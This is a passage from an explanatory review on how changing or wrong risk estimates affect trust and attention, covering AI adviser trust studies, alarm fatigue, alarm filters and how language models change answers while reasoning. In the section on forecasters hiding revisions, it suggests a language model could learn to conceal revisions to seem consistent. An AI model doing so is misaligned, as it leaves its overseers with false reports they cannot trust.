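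Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility. Their design supports only the narrower claim that self-correction did less harm than correction by someone else. No group talked to a Drew that made no mistake, or to one whose mistake went uncorrected, so the experiment can't show how much trust Drew lost because of the error itself.

It also doesn't show that people can tell a good correction from a bad one, because Drew's correction was always true. A model that raises its estimate to 40 per cent and then lowers it to 10, apologising each time, might keep people's trust even if its explanations had nothing to do with the dam. There is some reason to fear this. Among people whom Drew itself corrected, those who had told it more about themselves changed their minds more, although how much they had told it had no bearing on whether its claim about spinach was true.

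### An adviser that is always wrong

A reporter can also be wrong without changing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

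The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation. Only some of them had learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Told the answers? | Adviser always right so far | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |

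People adjusted to the adviser's record only if someone told them the correct answers. When no one did, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the adviser's influence, since the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be chance. The rates in the first two experiments are higher partly because the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and participants who were only guessing would have switched about 40 per cent of the time. In the third experiment, the last question was the one each participant had been most confidently right about, and the adviser still talked many of them out of the correct answer.

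Participants sometimes resisted individual falsehoods. In the early conversations of the second experiment, which mostly concerned questions people felt sure about, an adviser that disagreed with them persuaded them 83 per cent of the time when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong. But they didn't carry this scepticism over to the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

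Trust in AI advice also started high. In a fourth experiment, in which participants did learn the answers, they sided with an AI adviser in 83 per cent of first disagreements and with a human adviser in 50 per cent, before either had a track record. An overseer may likewise trust a new warning system from the first day and lose trust only after seeing evidence that it fails.

People do not always act in line with the trust they report. In the first experiment, 61 per cent of participants accepted the always-wrong adviser's answer in the last conversation, yet in a survey afterwards they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. The snow and chatbot studies relied mainly on ratings, so a fall of a third of a point does not necessarily mean that anyone would ignore a warning.

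The advisers in these experiments were wrong on purpose, and participants risked no money or lives on the answers, so the percentages themselves may not carry over to a control room. The need for feedback probably does, and feedback on rare dangers is slow. When a system reports a 20 per cent chance of failure and the dam holds, it may have been right, because four dams in five should hold after such a warning. Even if the true chance were close to zero, an engineer would need about 14 of these warnings without a failure before she could reject the 20 per cent with the confidence that scientists usually require. (A run that long would have a probability of 0.8 multiplied by itself 14 times, or about 4 per cent, if the warnings were right.)

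### When should a change lower trust?

These results describe how people respond to revisions, which may differ from how they should. A revision should lower trust in a reporter only if unreliable reporters make that kind of revision more often than reliable ones.

By that standard, the students in the first three snow experiments were too harsh on changed forecasts. Tuesday's forecasts were right equally often whether or not they had changed, so accuracy didn't justify the lower ratings that students gave changed forecasts before the outcome. The students couldn't have known this at the start, and in real weather a changing forecast may well mean that the storm is hard to predict. But in the forecasts from the 2017 storm, Tuesday's figure was exactly right 22 per cent of the time and Monday's 15 per cent, so anyone who trusted that forecaster less for updating would have been penalizing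 an improvement. In the forecasting tournament, too, people who revised often were more accurate.

The participants who kept following an adviser that was always wrong made the opposite mistake. This was harder to justify when they knew the adviser's record, but even those who didn't know it had already rejected some of the adviser's claims and could have trusted the adviser less because of them.

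A single revision is weak evidence that a reporter is unreliable, because good and bad reporters both revise. Several large reversals with no new information to explain them are much stronger evidence, because good reporters seldom make them. These experiments don't show whether people lose more trust after such reversals than after a single revision.

### Why forecasters may hide their revisions

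On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters in western Washington warned of extraordinary winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The storm shrank and moved out to sea, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. Burgeno says the forecasters had kept the warning consistent to preserve trust. She also cites interviews in which forecasters suggested they are more likely to hold back a change when it would lower the forecast, which can leave a warning in place after the evidence for it has gone.

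A forecaster might do this even if the clients are perfectly rational. Suppose there are 100 forecasters, 50 skilled and 50 ordinary, and clients can't tell which are which. On Monday each predicts whether a storm will hit on Wednesday. The skilled ones are right 90 per cent of the time and the ordinary ones 60 per cent. On Tuesday they all learn the correct answer from new data.

If everyone is honest, 5 skilled forecasters and 20 ordinary ones change their forecast on Tuesday, so clients who see a change can work out that the forecaster has only a 20 per cent chance of being skilled. Of the 75 who don't change, 45 are skilled, or 60 per cent. A forecaster who was wrong on Monday can therefore raise clients' estimate of the chance that he is skilled from 20 to 60 per cent by repeating a forecast he now knows is false.

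The clients in this example are right to think less of forecasters who change their forecasts. But they would be badly mistaken to distrust the new forecasts, because every forecast that honest forecasters give on Tuesday is correct.

If all forecasters hide their revisions, clients eventually can't use steadiness to tell skilled forecasters from ordinary ones. Clients also get 25 wrong forecasts on Tuesday when they could have had none.

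On Wednesday clients can see who was wrong on Monday, and hiding a revision no longer helps the forecaster. If clients also resent the wrong forecast, as Burgeno's students did, hiding the revision leaves the forecaster worse off. Forecasters are therefore most tempted to hide revisions when the outcome comes late or never. For example, if the engineer lowers the reservoir in response to a warning, nobody finds out whether the dam would have failed. A language model could acquire the same habit if its training rewarded it for seeming consistent.

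*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) shows that the wish to look skilled can also make people exaggerate. In its model, managers make a series of investment decisions and want to seem quick to learn. A talented manager has more precise information and so should act on it more strongly. At first, managers overreact to their own information to look talented. Later, they respond too little to new information, because a large change would suggest that their earlier information was poor. At the dam, good data might justify raising the estimate from 5 to 40 per cent, and vague data only to 10. Someone with vague data who wanted to seem well informed would report more than 10 and then be reluctant to lower the estimate.

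Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, model forecasters whose clients judge them by the pattern of their forecasts before the outcome is known. Each forecaster balances accuracy against copying the pattern typical of skilled forecasters. If skilled forecasters revise little because they start closer to the truth, less skilled ones will revise too little.

Ehrbeck and Waldmann tested the idea that forecasters hide revisions to look skilled, and professional forecasts of American interest rates contradicted it. The forecasts were biased towards the patterns typical of forecasters with large errors, which suggested ordinary misjudgement more than strategy. Nordhaus found that economic forecasters tended to make successive revisions in the same direction. That fits the idea of hidden revisions better, but forecasters who were simply slow to absorb news would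 have produced the same pattern.

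## What do repeated and flickering alarms do to attention?

People can read a forecast when it suits them, but an alarm interrupts whatever they are doing. Many monitoring systems sound an alarm whenever a value rises above a set level. If the dam system does so at 30 per cent, the alarm will sound, stop, sound again and stop within ten minutes as the estimate goes from 5 to 40, 10, 55 and 20. Each time it sounds, the engineer has to decide whether to leave her other work.

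### False, repeated and chattering alarms

An alarm is false if it sounds when there is no danger. It is repeated if it sounds again for a condition the same person has already heard about, whether or not the condition is real. It chatters if it switches on and off rapidly, usually because the value behind it is hovering around the alarm level. A changing estimate can cause all three. If the dam is safe, both of its alarms are false and the second is also a repeat. They would become chatter if the estimate swung back and forth across 30 per cent more quickly.

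Repeated alarms can be accurate. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes an intensive-care patient whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute while the monitor's upper limit was 130. In six days the monitor produced 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for an irregular rhythm that the patient had all the time. Most of these alarms were probably correct, but after the first few they gave the staff no new information. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent text message, but nobody did.

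Even a well-calibrated system gives false alarms. If its estimate is 30 per cent each time it sounds an alarm, about 70 in every 100 alarms will be false. An engineer who wanted most alarms to be true would have to set the alarm threshold above 50 per cent, but would then get less warning of some real failures.

### Alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the full set of recordings and judged 88.8 per cent false.

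A single patient, whose heart gave weak signals in most of the monitor's channels, caused 45 per cent of those 12,671 alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms were false too. The false-alarm rate was 32 per cent for ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest, and 95 per cent for a slower rhythm that needs no treatment in hospital. A nurse who judged all alarms by the overall rate would greatly underestimate how often the most serious kind is real.

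Even true alarms often required no action. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm. Excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 were true. Only 12 of these 168 were for episodes that reached 30 seconds, when guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

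Drew and colleagues measured how much alarm noise there was, but not how staff responded to it. They do describe a patient who died after a cardiac arrest. A monitor had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate beforehand, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing it. Federal investigators concluded in 2010 that alarm fatigue, in which people who hear too many alarms become less responsive to them, had contributed to the death.

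### Reminders that clinicians reject

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) measured how 112 primary-care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York responded to alerts from 2010 to mid-2013. Their record system showed them 1.27 million reminders, such as for a vaccination that was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats for the same patient within a year.

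The researchers compared two explanations for alert fatigue, which they called cognitive overload and desensitisation. People may receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they may gradually get used to an alert and stop noticing it. The remedy for overload is to send fewer useless alerts, and the remedy for desensitisation is to replace old alerts or change how they look.

The results fitted overload better than desensitisation. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit, so an acceptance rate of 20 per cent would fall to 14. Acceptance was also 10 per cent lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Desensitisation should make acceptance of a new reminder start high and then decline,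 but only one of six new reminders showed this pattern. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

The study compared clinicians rather than running an experiment, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians rejected 88 per cent of repeated reminders if they had rejected the first one, and 52 per cent if they had accepted it. Some of these rejections may have been good judgement, since a doctor who has rightly decided that a patient doesn't need a test should reject every repeat. Ancker and colleagues did not check which rejections were right.

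They cite a randomised trial of public health messages, which is better evidence that volume itself does harm. Each additional message per week cut the odds that people remembered what a message said by 41 per cent. In another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. So desensitisation probably happens with some alerts, even if it wasn't the main problem in New York.

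Ignoring a repeated alarm is most dangerous when it looks like the last one but is based on new evidence, as the dam's second alarm may be.

### Alerts from newer systems

Automated monitoring has since spread well beyond intensive care. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from sensors worn by patients. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Staff sometimes ignored alarms, and in some studies they had deliberately switched them off because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. These counts don't show how large the harm was, and the negative effects included extra work as well as missed warnings.

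Another 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, looks at how people and AI systems work together to prevent drug errors. It cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. This is weak evidence that the extra alerts caused the difference, because the nurses rated their own vigilance and those with the most alerts may also have had the sickest patients.

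The review also describes machine-learning programs that suppress alerts based on how each prescriber has responded to them. Studies at single sites have found this feasible, but a program that learns from rejections can't easily distinguish good judgement from fatigue. The clinicians in New York rejected more than 99 per cent of drug warnings, so a program trained on their behaviour might hide nearly all of them, including the few that mattered.

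### When false alarms do not breed neglect

The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms make people respond late, or not at all, to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for it among air traffic controllers, whose computers warn them when two aircraft may come too close. They examined radar records around 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47 per cent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones and no slower to react to them, which suggests that they had not learned to ignore the alerts. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

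In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots performed a simulated task resembling flight control while watching for other aircraft with the help of an alerting system. As the system gave more false alerts, the pilots complied with it less and got better at the flying task, because ignoring alerts freed their attention for flying.

The difference may depend on what people were doing when the alert came. Keeping aircraft apart is a controller's main job, and the radar screen lets them check an alert at a glance. The student pilots had to take attention away from flying. Clinicians, like the pilots, are often busy with another task. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update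 the patient's resuscitation status instead. False alarms therefore seem to do the least harm when people are already watching for the same danger and can check an alarm quickly. None of these studies varied both conditions, so this is an inference from comparing them.

False alarms may also worsen responses to other alarms. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined a system in West Africa where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. It warns that controllers may also come to disregard other alarms that sound the same as these alerts.

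People may not feel tired of alarms they have stopped using. Some participants in the interview study said poor alerts caused them less fatigue because they didn't rely on those alerts. To learn whether a warning system still works, an overseer should therefore measure how often people respond to true alarms, as Wickens and colleagues did, as well as ask how tiring the alarms are.

Ancker and colleagues mention another possible mechanism, probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as have proved worthwhile. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 10 alarms in 100 are true and someone answers 10 at random, they will catch only one true alarm on average. If each alarm takes only a few seconds to check, they would do much better to check all 100.

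The engineer at the dam is like the controllers if the gauge readings appear beside the estimate and she already knows what they usually look like. If she sees only a percentage while doing another job, she is more like the student pilots.

### How engineers measure chatter

Refineries, power stations and chemical plants have two closely related alarm standards: ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to the introduction to IEC 62682, its first edition was adapted from ISA-18.2.

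Wang and Chen (2014), in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation*, quote ISA-18.2's definition of a chattering alarm as one that keeps going on and off within a short time. The definition gives no exact time, but the standard suggests looking first for alarms that repeat more than three times a minute. Operators can rarely fix anything within 20 seconds, so an alarm that clears and returns that quickly has probably done so by itself. According to Wang and Chen, around half of all the alarms that operators receive are chattering alarms.

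Engineers can measure chatter from the gaps between the starts of consecutive alarms. The chattering index is the average of 1 divided by each gap in seconds, and an index of 0.05 or more counts as chatter. For example, gaps of 5, 10 and 300 seconds give 0.2, 0.1 and 0.003, which average about 0.1, twice the threshold.

The index misses some chatter. An alarm that flashes for two seconds once an hour has an index close to zero, although nobody could act on so brief a flash. Wang and Chen therefore look at how long each alarm stays on and how long it stays off, and treat anything under 20 seconds as chatter. At a Chinese power station, they found a temperature alarm that had sounded 1,117 times in 24 hours, never for as long as six seconds. A water-level alarm there had chattered since the plant began operating more than six months earlier, and the operators did not respond to it.

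Under these rules, the dam's alarm does not chatter. If its reports come two minutes apart, the two alarms start four minutes apart and the index is 1/240, or 0.004. But the 20-second limit suits operators who can respond by closing a valve. Evacuating a town takes hours, so even an alarm that reverses every few minutes changes too fast for the engineer to act on each change.

### Deadbands and delays

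Engineers usually reduce chatter with a deadband or a delay. A deadband sets the level for clearing a high alarm below the level for raising it. In *OperAItor* (2026), which tests language-model agents that run a chemical process, a high alarm with level L and deadband h switches on when the value reaches L and off only when it falls below L − h. With L at 30 and h at 2, an estimate that wavers between 29 and 31 raises one alarm instead of a new one each time it reaches 30.

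An alarm with an on-delay sounds only after the value has stayed above the alarm level for a set time or number of readings. An alarm with an off-delay sounds at once but clears only after the value has stayed below that level for a set period. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) describes an on-delay for a machine-learning system that detects surges of liquid in pipelines. Each positive prediction adds 1 to a counter, a negative one resets it to zero, and the system raises an alert only when the counter reaches a set minimum.

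Here is what each method does to the dam series with an alarm level of 30 per cent:

| Rule | 5 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 20 | Changes of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | off | on | off | on | off | 4 |
| deadband, clears below 20 | off | on | off | on | on | 3 |
| deadband, clears below 8 | off | on | on | on | on | 1 |
| off-delay of two readings | off | on | on | on | on | 1 |
| on-delay of two readings | off | off | off | off | off | 0 |

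The same five estimates could give the engineer a continuous alarm from the second report onwards or no alarm at all. The wider deadband leaves a false alarm on until the estimate drops below 8 per cent if the dam is sound, while the on-delay suppresses the only warning if the dam is failing. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) acknowledges that deadbands and delays can leave an alarm on when the condition is false or off when it is true.

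A deadband can also hide a worsening estimate. Once the alarm is on, the rise from 10 to 55 per cent does not trigger a new sound, and an engineer who has silenced the alarm may miss the rise. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging industrial data, describes two solutions. An alarm can have a second, higher limit with its own deadband, or it can sound again after it has been on for a set time. With a second limit at 50 per cent, the engineer would hear a separate alarm at the fourth report.

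### What an on-delay costs

An on-delay costs the most when a danger makes the estimate erratic. Wang and Chen give a formula for the average wait. If each report is above the alarm level with probability p, independently of the others, an on-delay of m readings takes this many reports on average to raise the alarm:

(1 − pᵐ) ÷ ((1 − p) × pᵐ)

| Readings required in a row | Danger shows in 9 reports out of 10 | Danger shows in half the reports |
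|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 30 |

If a dam is failing and the estimate is high in nine reports out of ten, requiring three high readings in a row delays the alarm by only a few reports. If shifting ground has also damaged the gauges, so that the estimate is high only half the time, the alarm takes 14 reports on average, or 28 minutes at one report every two minutes. The dam series alternates and never gives two high readings in a row, so this rule would not have raised the alarm at all. A rule requiring two high readings out of the last three would have raised it at the fourth report.

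On-delays are easiest to justify when people know how long the real danger lasts. In one of the units that Drew and colleagues studied, monitors gave 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart trace that can mean the heart is getting too little blood. Doctors interpret the change that way only if it lasts at least a minute, and 91 per cent of the alarms were shorter. A one-minute delay would have removed most of them with little risk. Nobody knows as much about how long a language model's estimate would stay above 30 per cent if a dam were failing. A filter can also fail in a way its designers did not foresee, as the one on Qantas flight 72 did.

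With enough past cases, designers can choose a filter by its results. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) did this for programs that estimate the chance of a bad outcome in office work, such as an unpaid traffic fine or a benefit paid in error. The study searched for the combination of alarm level and on-delay with the lowest total cost, counting the cost of stepping in, of stepping in needlessly and of the bad outcome. Adding a delay lowered the cost because it avoided alarms caused by brief jumps in the estimate.

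They had more than 30,000 past cases of each kind, and their mistakes cost money, whereas an engineer has few dam failures to learn from, and people could die if an alarm comes late. If she requires two high readings in a row, she will have fewer needless interruptions, but some real failures will be reported late or not at all. She accepts that tradeoff even if she chose the rule only because the alarm kept going off.

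## When a language model changes its answer while reasoning, is it more likely to be wrong?

An alarm filter uses only the sequence of estimates. When a language model produces them, the engineer can also read what it wrote between estimates, stop its reasoning early and ask for an answer, or ask the same question again. Researchers have tried each of these on questions with known answers. A model is somewhat more likely to be wrong when its answer wavers, but the link is weak, and models also reach many wrong answers without wavering.

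### Where the change happens

Many language models now write out their reasoning step by step, in a reasoning trace, before they answer. An estimate can change within one trace, between two traces on the same question, or because the model has received new information. In all three cases, the engineer's screen shows only the new number.

To study changes within a trace, researchers can stop the model partway and force it to answer at once, which turns its working notes into a conclusion, or have it write the rest of the trace again and see what answer it reaches. They can also leave the trace alone and examine the model's probabilities for each word. To find differences between traces, they ask the same question many times. To measure the effect of news, they ask the model for a probability before and after showing it the news.

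### Uncertainty behind the words

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for signs of a wrong answer in the word probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token before picking one. The researchers recorded the 50 likeliest candidates at each step and calculated

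instability = D + λH

H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. It is 0 when one candidate is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the probabilities have changed since the previous step:

D = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

Here p and q are a token's old and new probabilities, and m is the average of the two. D is 0 if nothing has changed and 0.69 if the two lists of candidates have no token in common. Chen and colleagues set λ to 1 and scored each trace by its highest instability at any step.

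They then checked how well the score separated wrong answers from right ones, using a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

| Test | Models | Answers that were right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: 1,319 school maths problems | six | 30% to 75% | 0.64 to 0.71 |
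| HotpotQA: 7,405 questions that draw on several texts | the same six | 41% to 70% | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| ReClor: 300 logic questions | one | 3% | 0.05 |

The first two rows show a real but modest link between unstable answers and wrong ones. When a small Llama model answered 300 of the maths problems, the most stable fifth of its answers were right 18 percentage points more often than the least stable fifth.

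On ReClor the link between instability and error reversed, and the few right answers nearly always came from the more unstable traces. The model got only about eight of the 300 questions right, so the exact size of the reversal means little. But the roughly 290 wrong answers show that a model can be wrong repeatedly without much instability.

Despite its name, the score measures uncertainty far more than change. On the 300 maths problems, entropy alone had an AUC of 0.650, divergence alone had 0.511, hardly better than guessing, and the two together had 0.657. Divergence probably adds little because, in ordinary writing, the candidates for one word have little in common with the candidates for the next, so it is close to its maximum most of the time and distinguishes traces poorly. A wrong answer was therefore more likely when the model's uncertainty about the next word had been very high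 at some point, which is different from the model reaching one answer and then switching to another.

All six models were also small, with between half a billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The link did not weaken with size among the three Llama models, but the largest of them is far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### Early and late peaks

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the timing of the instability matters. They took 100 traces in which the smallest Llama model, with about a billion parameters, solved school maths problems, and noted where the instability peaked in each trace.

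| Position of the peak | Traces | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| first quarter of the trace | 57 | 46% |
| second quarter | 29 | 35% |
| second half | 14 | 14% |

They call early instability corrective and late instability destructive. Their explanation is that a model that runs into difficulty early has enough of the trace left to recover, while a model that runs into difficulty near the end does not.

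The last row rests on 14 traces, two of which ended in the right answer. But when the researchers looked only at the first 50 tokens of each trace, so that no peak was close to the end of a long answer, accuracy still fell from 54 per cent for the earliest peaks to 28 per cent for the latest.

But the timing may reflect how hard the problem is rather than whether the model has time to recover from a mistake. A model may be unsure only of how to begin an easy problem, because many openings would work, but still be unsure when it reaches the crucial calculation in a hard one. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the position of the peak causes success or failure. An engineer who sees the dam model waver in the last lines of its trace has slightly more reason to doubt the result than if it had wavered at the start, but nobody has shown that late wavering is a sign of error in estimates of danger.

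### Brief flips and lasting switches

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what the model would have answered at each point in its reasoning, which token probabilities can't show. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, added the marker that normally ends it and the opening words of an answer, and recorded how the model completed the answer.

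Suppose the list for a multiple-choice question is C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D. The answer switches three times, but B lasts for only one sentence. Datta and colleagues call this a transient flip, which they define as a departure of at most three steps followed by a return to the earlier answer. To filter these out, they count a new answer only after it has lasted for a set number of sentences. If that number is three, B never counts, D counts from its third appearance, and the list contains one switch.

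The rule makes a large difference. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Task | Answer never changes | Switches per trace | Switches that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiple-choice questions | 59% | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| maths problems | 19% | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| writing a search query | 54% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| choosing a software tool | 98% | 0.2 | 0.02 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a larger public model from OpenAI, changed its answer 13 times per maths problem on average at its most thorough setting, but only 2.4 of those changes lasted.

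Many of the flips probably mean little. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded whichever option had the highest probability. If two options stand at 51 and 49 per cent, a sentence that moves each by two points reverses the recorded answer, although the model's view has hardly changed. An overseer who asks for a yes or no may therefore see reversals where a percentage would show only a slight drift. This doesn't explain the dam system's swings, because it reported percentages, which moved by 30 points or more.

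The persistence rule works like the on-delay in the previous section, but applies to sentences instead of alarm readings, so it also detects real switches late. If a new answer must last for three sentences to count, the rule misses any switch in the last two, even one that determines the answer the user receives.

An answer can be wrong even if the model makes few lasting switches, because the counts only measure when the answer settles. A model that misreads the question in its first sentence may keep the same wrong option until the end.

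### Right answers waver too

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning traces that led to the right answer. They cut each trace at many points, had the model finish it 128 times from each point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. The share of successes shows how promising the trace was at that point.

In one trace by a model with 7 billion parameters, the share fell while the model pursued a dead end. It rose when the model inferred that two unknowns had to be equal, and again when it solved the equation. Across six models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on problems from an American mathematics competition, the share rose steadily in only 15 to 45 per cent of the traces that led to a right answer, and dropped sharply in 5 to 41 per cent.

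Bachmann and colleagues were surprised by this because they had proved that the share of successes rises on average along traces that end correctly. But the share can still fall along individual traces, and some falls are unavoidable. At any point in a trace, the true chance of success equals the average of the chances after each possible next word, weighted by how likely each word is. It therefore behaves like a coherent reporter's estimate, and the same limits on movement apply. On a problem that the model solves 30 per cent of the time, the chance of success starts at 0.3 and ends at 0 or 1, so its movement averages 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, however orderly the writing looks.

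The same method also identifies right answers that were probably guesses. In 20 per cent of the successful traces by the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the chance of success stayed near zero until very late and then rose sharply. Bachmann and colleagues read these traces and found that the model was usually guessing, sometimes explicitly. None of the successful traces by Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, showed this pattern.

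### Which answers come back?

If changes of answer within a trace are a poor guide to error, comparing several traces may be a better one, though some variation between them is normal. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran the same forecasting program twice on 500 questions, changing only the random choices. Its estimates differed by 6 percentage points on average, and about 12 per cent of them crossed the 50 per cent line. Each estimate was already the median of five answers, so single answers presumably varied more.

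Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, combined repetition with cutting. They let a model answer a question, kept the first three-quarters of its trace, and had it write the rest again. They then checked whether the same answer came back. They tried this with five models of 9 to 120 billion parameters on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-level science questions. In all 20 combinations of model and test, right answers came back more often than wrong ones, though the size of the gap varied a great deal:

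| Model and test | Right answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 66% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 (maths) | 96% | 62% |
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo 2025 (maths) | 76% | 15% |
| Nemotron2-9B, science | 45% | 38% |

In the test behind the first row, GPT-OSS-120B answered about 34 per cent of the science questions correctly. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 34 of them right, and the rates in the table apply to all of them. About 22 of the right answers and 15 of the 66 wrong ones are reproduced. A reproduced answer is then right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for one that isn't reproduced. The difference is useful, but about 40 per cent of the reproduced answers are still wrong. In the second row, most wrong answers were reproduced.

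Iwase and colleagues used the signal to improve voting. The usual way to combine many traces is to take the most frequent answer, which fails if the model is wrong more often than right in the same way. They gave extra weight to answers that came back. In the simplest case, with only two possible answers, the right one wins in the long run if

share of right answers > W ÷ (R + W)

where R and W are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. With 66 and 22 per cent, the threshold is about 25 per cent, while plain voting needs more than 50. In practice, weighted voting typically matched the best accuracy of plain voting with less than a quarter of the text.

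So reproducibility is better evidence of correctness than a smooth trace is. But it can miss early errors, because each new ending builds on the same beginning. If the dam model misreads a gauge in its first paragraph, every ending will inherit the error. A fresh trace might avoid it, unless the model tends to misread that gauge. An engineer would also have to decide how close two estimates must be to count as the same answer, since a model that first reports 40 per cent will seldom report exactly 40 again.

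### Too attached to the first view

The answer to a maths problem is either right or wrong, but a probability of 40 per cent is neither, so researchers need another way to judge how a model revises it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the rule that a coherent reporter's revisions average zero whatever its present estimate is. They collected pairs of estimates, one from before a stretch of reasoning and one from after it, and fitted a straight line:

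revision = M × starting estimate + constant + error

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, is zero for a coherent reporter. If it is positive, high estimates tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the model moves further in the direction it already favoured. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from an internet forum, and on whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. GPT-4o, one of the six models, also read each step of the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported the claim, from 0 to 1. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people who rated a small sample. Each model did each task with no special instructions, when told to think critically, and when told to hold on to its first view. For ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this gave 54 combinations of model, task and instruction.

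The score was positive in 51 of them, and 48 of those results are unlikely to be due to chance. Oddly, the three negative scores all came from models told to keep their first view. Telling a model to think critically hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores was clearly different from zero.

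The average score for ordinary reasoning was 0.037 on forecasts and 0.103 on contested opinions. At 0.103, two estimates that start at 30 and 70 per cent move about 4 points further apart in the first step. If the gap kept growing at the same rate for five steps, it would go from 40 points to about 65. At 0.037, it would reach about 48.

Random errors by the judging model can't explain the positive scores, because they would have the opposite effect. If the judge rated a starting view too high, its next rating would tend to be lower, which would look like a move back towards the middle. Cautious writing is a more serious alternative explanation. A model might open with a balanced introduction to a conclusion it already favoured, and the judge would rate the shift from introduction to conclusion as growing confidence.

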